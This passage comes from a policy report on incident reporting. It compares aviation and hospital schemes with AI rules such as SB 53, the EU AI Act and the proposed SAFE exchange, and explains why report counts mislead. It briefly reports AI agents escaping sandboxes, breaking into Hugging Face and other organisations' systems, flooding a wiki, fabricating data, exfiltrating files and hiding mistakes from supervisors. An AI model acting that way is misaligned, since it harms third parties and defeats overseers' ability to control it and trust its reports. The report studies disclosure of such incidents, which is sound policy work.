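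The requirement applies to the trust, though, and a nurse still has to notice an incident and decide to record it. Requiring trusts to connect can therefore standardise reports without doing much to reduce under-reporting.

In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 goes further and requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed occurrences within the 72-hour deadlines described earlier. It also requires organisations to run a voluntary reporting channel for everything else. The organisations' and authorities' databases have to be compatible with ICAO's ADREP taxonomy, so the people who maintain the data are responsible for the common format, and pilots don't have to learn it.

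The regulation combines this duty with protection for people who report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and states generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report. The protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation shows that compulsory reporting does not have to be punitive. It requires reports from staff who might otherwise avoid the paperwork, while giving them less reason to fear the consequences.

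### Deadlines and recipients for AI incidents

AI companies already have some duties to report. The table compares the main ones with SAFE, an industry proposal.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | The national market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
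| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, as the governor announced at signing |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | SAFE, in confidence | Four business days |

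The short deadlines matter only once a company has found something reportable. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026). The deadline therefore never begins for a developer that never searches its logs. The narrow definitions of an incident, covered earlier, exclude most of what developers do discover. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported.

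Californian reports also go to the state, not the public. KQED contrasts this with the state's data breach rule, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches publicly. Confidentiality should encourage candour, but other developers learn nothing from a report that stays in one state office. Arnold and Llerena argue that this wastes information, since most of the work is in producing the report. They want states to share reports with the federal government and, where safe, with companies that have the same weakness.

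California has another source of information that could make up for some of this. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In principle, such a summary could mention a near miss that falls below the reporting threshold. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough risk assessments if a duty applies only when they do one and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

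The EU's rules reached further than California's in at least one case. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, which Californian officials considered outside their law. GovAI also points out that the EU doesn't require independent investigations of incidents or make developers routinely share what they learn.

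A company could soon have to report the same serious incident to the EU, California and New York, on different forms and by different deadlines. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the state to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, but no such rules exist yet. In the meantime, it would help if the authorities shared a core set of fields and each added only the questions its own law requires. FLARE-AI, the form for reporting flaws, could let companies fill in these fields once and send them to several recipients, but the recipients would first have to agree to accept it.

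### SAFE, an exchange run by industry

On 4 August 2026, companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat worked on the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of what such a system can achieve.

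The draft is more specific than most of the laws. Members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would also report certain near misses. The first confidential report would be due within four business days, a public factual account within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

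The draft deals with the disputes over definitions through one rule: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company therefore couldn't stay silent because its agent mistook a real server for part of a test. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable, without anyone first having to prove deception or estimate catastrophic risk.

Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and records of what the agent did. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. Keeping these records could be the most valuable part of the plan, since investigators often can't tell why an agent failed without them. The idea borrows from flight recorders, which provide evidence even when people don't want to talk, rather than from ASRS, which relies on what pilots choose to report.

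SAFE cannot offer formal legal protection. Its supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence, because sharing details of an attacker is much less embarrassing than admitting that your own agent was the attacker. SAFE most needs reports from companies that build agents, but the companies most likely to join may be those that defend systems. Some big names were already missing when Nvidia launched the alliance in July, according to the headline of Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

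SAFE has made little visible progress since August. The Open Secure AI Alliance joined the Linux Foundation on 14 September, which gives it an established host (Linux Foundation, 2026). But the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE therefore appears to be a proposal and not yet a working exchange, and its deadlines are not binding.

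### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Most of what the public knows about agents escaping from tests in 2026 came from outsiders or from companies' own announcements. The table lists the main disclosures in order.

| Date | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim |
| 20 July | An unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub | OpenAI |
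| 21 July | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic |
| 4 September | OpenAI's agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki | Outside researchers |
| 16 September | Six more incidents had occurred during development at OpenAI | OpenAI |

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing records of its earlier cybersecurity tests. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) places this review after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other laboratories to review their own records. The incidents were already in Anthropic's records, but a reporting form would not have captured them until someone checked those records.

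The National Academies' committee describes a pilot at two hospitals in which software searched live patient records for signs of harm and found safety events at a substantially higher rate. AI developers could do this more easily than hospitals, because much of what an agent does is already logged as text. Requiring developers to search these logs regularly could therefore produce more reports than shortening the reporting deadline.

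The wiki episode shows the weakness of leaving disclosure to the company. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, already covered external reporting, but under the heading "critical safety incidents", the narrow term that the state laws use.

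OpenAI published the new framework on 16 September, along with the six further incidents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. Several of these incidents would fall below every legal threshold, so the framework could capture the minor events and near misses that the laws omit. But it is voluntary, and some safety researchers told Fortune (2026) before its release that a voluntary framework would not be enough.

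The company also controls how much outsiders can examine. Mission Local found that METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity for their report on the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but the report could miss causes of the breach, just as a crash investigation that excluded the airline's maintenance would miss the causes of many crashes.

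### Why a company is not like a pilot

What ASRS offers pilots in return for reporting works much less well for companies, although SAFE's supporters and several AI researchers use ASRS as their model.

Suppose a pilot makes a mistake, and there is a 20% chance that the FAA will notice and suspend the pilot's licence for 60 days. A pilot who stays silent then faces 12 days of suspension on average. Filing a report takes perhaps half an hour, doesn't make discovery more likely, and removes the penalty if the FAA does find out, so almost any pilot would file.

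Now suppose an AI company has an incident that would cost it $10 million in lost business and legal fees if it became public, and that the chance of it becoming public without a report is also 20%. Staying silent costs the company $2 million on average, while disclosure costs the full $10 million unless the report stays confidential or the law protects the company from most of the consequences. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make disclosure cheaper. SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering the incident, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

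These figures are invented and leave out companies' concern for safety and for their reputation for honesty, but they illustrate why detection matters so much. In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores points out that controllers and military radar can detect an aircraft without a report from the pilot, whereas an AI regulator sees only what the developer chooses to show. Limited immunity appeals to pilots partly because the authorities might catch them anyway.

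Reports are also harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, so a report about a misheard clearance could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and anyone who follows the news would be able to tell which one had reported hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company.

Pilots can trust the FAA's promise not to use their reports against them because the FAA controls the penalty they fear most. No single body can offer an AI company the same protection, because the company may face action from the EU, several American states, customers, shareholders and the firm that its agent broke into. Even if one regulator agreed not to use a report, the others could still act. For example, Mission Local reported that California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face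 breach, even though the state's emergency office considered it below the reporting threshold. Flores also thinks that lawmakers would find it hard to justify immunity for AI companies after so many escapes, and the public might well agree.

SAFE's intermediary would also differ from ASRS's. Accascina notes that NASA is neither the regulator nor an airline, while SAFE's draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to any international public institution. The Linux Foundation proposes that no vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. Accascina replies that an exchange that defines and investigates incidents does some of the work of government, and that legitimacy is hard to add later. The body that manages internet addresses, for example, took until 2016 to settle a dispute about its accountability that began in 1998. Accascina would keep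 individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, as ASRS does.

The closest equivalent to a pilot is probably an engineer at an AI laboratory. There are thousands of these engineers, they see near misses first, and they mainly fear their own employer. SB 53 protects employees who report potential violations, but an engineer who notices that an agent almost escaped its sandbox may have no violation to report. In American aviation, the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, technicians and cabin crew, according to Wei and Heim. A public body outside the regulator could run a similar channel for AI staff and remove names before anyone else reads the reports. The channel would need a legal guarantee that reporting doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement. Even with names removed, small teams would be easy to identify.

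### Voluntary, compulsory or both

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it brings in events no law could define in advance, from people who have no reason to minimise them. Regulators have difficulty collecting such reports because the threat of a fine discourages reporting. Voluntary systems can also start quickly. For example, SAFE's draft appeared about a week after its alliance formed.

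However, voluntary reporting distorts the picture of which organisations have problems. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those which stay quiet. Ranking laboratories by the incidents they disclosed in the summer of 2026 would have put the most forthcoming ones at the bottom. CSET reviewed health care, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in health care had led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared. The PSO programme supports that finding, even though it offered its members more than SAFE does, including protection in federal law.

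A legal duty puts the same burden on every company, and is the only realistic way to get reports from one that would prefer to say nothing. But companies do little more than the wording requires. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require little beyond a date and a short summary. A broad duty with heavy penalties would also encourage companies to have lawyers write the reports, which would probably make the section on causes less useful.

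CSET recommends combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public, all with a standard set of information. Wei and Heim's example of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife shows the value of several sources. One study estimated that 91% of such collisions reached the FAA, mostly through one main system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that somebody else had also reported. For AI, Hugging Face and Railway were in a similar position to air traffic staff, because each knew things that the agent's developer did not. Using several sources also produces duplicate reports, and England's experience with two systems suggests that every report should carry a shared incident number from the start.

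A mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting seems right for AI, provided that each serves a different purpose. The compulsory part could be a short notice of any event on a list of easily recognised events, such as an agent entering a third party's system, whether or not it does any harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company busy containing an incident could send only this notice and give the details later, and that it could report less urgent events periodically in anonymised batches. GovAI would also include near misses and events during training and internal use, set rules on which data developers must keep, and have the most serious cases investigated independently.

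GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours, which would protect a company that reports early and candidly. A pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much protection would be enough. The safe harbour could protect the company from fines for what it reports, but not from having to compensate the people harmed, and it should end if the company deletes its logs or leaves out something important. Aviation's exceptions for deliberate violations and accidents are a good precedent. To test the safe harbour, the organisers could independently search preserved logs for incidents and check how many the companies had reported. If companies reported 80% of those incidents with protection and 30% without it, lawmakers would have better evidence than any of the older schemes gave them.

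## What can be learned from the collected reports

If a safe harbour raised the share of incidents that AI companies report from 30% to 80%, the number of reports would more than double, even if the companies had no more incidents than before. A count of reports is therefore not a rate of events. It is the product of three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{event rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

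Exposure is the number of opportunities for something to go wrong, such as flights, patients or conversations with a chatbot. The table gives invented figures for a hospital's drug infusions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusions | 100,000 | 125,000 | +25% |
| Errors per 1,000 infusions | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Errors | 2,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 20% | Doubled |
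| Reports | 200 | 400 | +100% |
| Reports per 1,000 infusions | 2 | 3.2 | +60% |

Reports of infusion errors doubled even though infusions became safer, because staff reported a larger share of the errors. The hospital can't correct for this by dividing the number of reports by the number of infusions, because it can't see that the share has changed.

When staff report only a small share of events, a small change in their reporting habits has a large effect on the number of reports. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of patients' notes in which England's NRLS had picked up only 5% of harmful errors. If staff had reported one more harmful error in every 20, the number of reports would have doubled.

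Exposure can also change suddenly. NASA's scheme, ASRS, received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) attributes the drop to reduced flying during the pandemic. By 2023 the total was back to 106,087, slightly below the 2019 figure, so much of the surge since 2020 probably came from the return of flying. NASA called the surge a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

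Reports from American charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season and better safety could explain the drop, but adds that people may have been reporting less of what happened. That last possibility belongs on the list, because report counts could never reveal a problem if every rise were credited to a healthy culture and every fall to safer flying.

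### Comparing hospitals by their reports

English regulators have used reporting rates to help judge hospital safety. To test this practice, Howell and colleagues calculated the number of reports per 100 admissions at each acute hospital trust in 2011. They compared these rates with patients' ratings of their care and with a mortality index, which measures a hospital's deaths against the number expected for patients like its own.

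The reporting rate had almost no relationship with the mortality index (a rank correlation of −0.01) or with patients' ratings (0.09), where 0 means no relationship. An earlier study had also found no relationship and attributed this to low reporting in the NRLS's first years. By the time of the new study, reports had risen to more than a million a year, but there was still almost no relationship.

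A hospital's reporting rate may depend more on how willing its staff are to report than on how much goes wrong there. Rates were higher where surveyed staff said that their hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them about changes made as a result (0.20), and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but reporting rates had no significant correlation with whether staff had seen an incident in the past month (0.09).

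The mortality index is a poor measure of safety, as Howell and colleagues acknowledge, because it is only weakly related to avoidable deaths. Their results don't prove that reporting rates are useless, but a regulator who wants to use them to rank hospitals needs evidence that the ranking works, and this study found none. Counting only deaths would not help much, because the 688 deaths reported in 2011 averaged fewer than five per trust, so two or three extra reports could change a hospital's rank.

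Carl Macrae makes the broader criticism that health care collects too many reports and investigates too few. Macrae observes that other industries avoid overwhelming the people who review reports and use the reports to identify new risks, while health care tends to celebrate large numbers of reports and chart them by category. WHO warns that 1,000 reports may hold 1,000 people's first opinions about causes, so pooling reports is no substitute for an investigation.

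In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 narratives from primary care agree that simply seeking more reports is undesirable. They see more promise in targeted reporting and careful study of the narratives.

A reporting system can manage a large volume of reports if it has enough people to read them. ASRS received about 408 reports per working day in 2023, and two analysts screened each one. England's national system receives roughly 12,000 per working day, so it would need about 30 times as many analysts to do the same.

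### From one report to a change

A single pilot's report led Los Angeles airport to promise to repaint the "X". The pilot had noticed a concrete area beside Runway 25L that looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. According to Koteskey, in *ASRS Reporting*, NASA sent the airport a notice on 19 January 2023. The airport replied that it couldn't remove the pavement because it was part of a tunnel. The markings met the standards, but the airport accepted that they could be hard to see in bad weather. The reply doesn't show whether or when the airport repainted the "X".

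One report was enough because the airport could check it by looking at the pavement, without knowing how many pilots had been confused. One report was also enough for another 2023 notice, about a holding pattern that ran in different directions on two charts. According to NASA, the FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

Analysts need to phone the reporter to check some reports. A drone pilot reported flying at a model aircraft field under an authorisation that turned out not to cover the flights, and estimated that more than 100 people had done the same. An analyst called the pilot and confirmed the mistake. Analysts have to make these calls before they finish the analysis, because NASA then removes reporters' names and contact details.

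A single report can also prompt a search for similar cases. According to Hooey, the FAA found about 40 similar incidents and began a formal review after a pilot reported wing oscillations in light turbulence on an aircraft with winglets added after manufacture. Those incidents showed that the first report was not an isolated case, although they could not establish how often the problem occurred.

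Some reports describe nothing that anyone could repair. One pilot became so disoriented that the attitude indicator briefly seemed broken. The pilot decided to trust it, levelled the wings and stopped a fast descent. NASA published the account in *CALLBACK*, its monthly bulletin, which had more than 33,000 email subscribers in 2023. The bulletin passes on the lesson and shows reporters that someone reads their reports.

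These are examples that NASA chose to publicise, and many alerts achieve less. From 1999 to 2006, only 24% to 36% of alerts and notices received a response each year, according to NASA. Recipients may have fixed a problem without replying, or replied without fixing anything.

Medicine has fewer well-documented successes. At WHO's 2016 meeting, officials and experts called examples of improvements that came from analysing reports "very scarce". The NRLS did use reports to issue national safety warnings, and Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Patient safety's missing link* that a national system has an advantage in finding rare dangers. If a pump fault occurs once every ten years at each hospital, and staff report one case in ten, one hospital would receive a report about once a century, but a system covering 148 hospitals would receive about three every two years. National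 reviewers have to be willing to act on those few reports, because a clear trend might take decades to appear.

According to WHO, hospital patients around the world were dying after accidentally receiving too much potassium through a drip. Hospitals reduced the risk by locking up the concentrated solution and releasing it only with special authorisation, which made the mistake harder to make. WHO considers alerts and one-off training, by contrast, relatively weak ways to change practice. Its account of the potassium remedy gives no dates and doesn't trace the change to particular reports, so it is better evidence for the remedy than for incident reporting.

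### How people use AI incident counts

People use AI incident data to chart trends, rank risks and support policy proposals. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are increasing. Existing databases are poorly suited to answering that question.

An AI incident has to pass six filters before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The people running the database then have to pick up the report and accept it. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, the database would contain one in 64. If journalists then began reporting every case they heard about, the count would double without any change in AI.

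A few people can also have a large effect on the AIID. By the time of the study, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If some of the most active stopped, AI could seem to be getting safer because fewer incidents were being reported.

The table returns to Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, which covered American users seeking support, and shows how much the choice of count matters. All the figures come from the study or follow directly from it.

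| What an analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in OECD AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated cases covered by those AIID records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
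| Harmful responses as a share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

AIM's matching entries increased almost tenfold, but the number of individual cases rose only from one to three. Most of the other entries were duplicates, lawsuits over the same cases, or articles about chatbots in general. Two composite records account for most of the increase in the AIID estimate.

The estimates in the last three rows suggest that the total number of harmful responses rose while the rate per conversation fell. An analyst who looked only at the total could wrongly conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to use, while one who looked only at the rate could overlook 1.6 million additional harmful responses.

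The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT and relied on OpenAI's own figures for how often its models responded badly. OpenAI had tested the models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% figure may be too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and 32% to the conclusion that the trend could not be classified. They decided that the evidence on cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not support any trend.

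They are right that comparing two periods is safer than relying on a single total, because a bias that stays the same in both cancels out. But the bias from news coverage can change. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths drew attention to chatbots during these years and probably made journalists more likely to report similar cases.

Risk rankings have a similar problem, because some harms are much more newsworthy than others. Suppose chatbots give 100 shocking answers and the press covers half of them, while a credit-scoring system unfairly rejects 10,000 people and the press covers ten. Chatbots would rank as five times the bigger problem in the database. Companies with more users will also appear more often. ChatGPT had about 80% of chatbot use at the start of the two years and 60% at the end, so it would dominate the incident counts even if every chatbot were equally safe.

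Agreement between databases can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Popchanovska and colleagues found that types of response missing from an earlier MIT taxonomy, such as lawsuits and denials, made up 37% of the labels in both the AIID and AIAAIC, and 42% in AIM. The databases probably share many news stories, so these are not three independent results. Popchanovska and colleagues also describe the responses only as those reported in the media. Companies may fix many faults quietly, whereas a lawsuit is more likely to make the news.

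Some policy proposals can be justified without evidence that incidents are becoming more common. The title of a 2025 policy brief cited by Mengesha and colleagues begins "AI Incidents Are Rising" and goes on to call for American plans for when AI fails. Reported incidents have certainly risen, but the Hugging Face breach is a good reason to prepare for escaped agents even if such escapes are becoming rarer.

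### Which data suit which question

The table gives a judgement of what each kind of data can support.

| Data | Spotting a new hazard | Finding similar cases | Comparing organisations | Measuring a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | Yes, sometimes from one report | Yes | No | No |
| National hospital reports | Yes, if someone reads the serious ones | Yes | No | Only with separate evidence on how reporting has changed |
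| AI databases based on news | Yes, for harms that reach the press | Yes, after removing duplicates | No | Not on their own |
| Systematic counts with known exposure | Only hazards that the count covers | Sometimes | Yes, after adjusting for different conditions | Yes, if definitions stay the same |

Similar cases can be found even when the data are incomplete. Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014), in *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, grouped reported deaths to look for patterns that hospitals could act on. Missing reports would make the group sizes unreliable, but a recurring failure would still be worth investigating.

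Counts from ASRS's public database also depend on which reports NASA's analysts choose to code fully and include. In 2021, the analysts were fully processing every drone report, so drone reports could make up a larger share of the database than of all the reports NASA received.

To measure a trend, researchers need to look for events without depending on someone deciding to report them. Hospitals can review a sample of patients' notes or check every patient on a particular day, two of the methods listed in *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?*. Surveys are another option, but they need careful design. The National Academies found that a NASA survey of pilots had combined very different parts of aviation, used vague definitions, and asked about things that pilots could not have known without analysing the flight afterwards.

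Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI with both compulsory crash reports and published figures on how much they are used. Waymo announced that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. The cars therefore drove about as many miles in those seven months as in all the years before, and if they were equally safe in both periods, they would have had about as many crashes in each.
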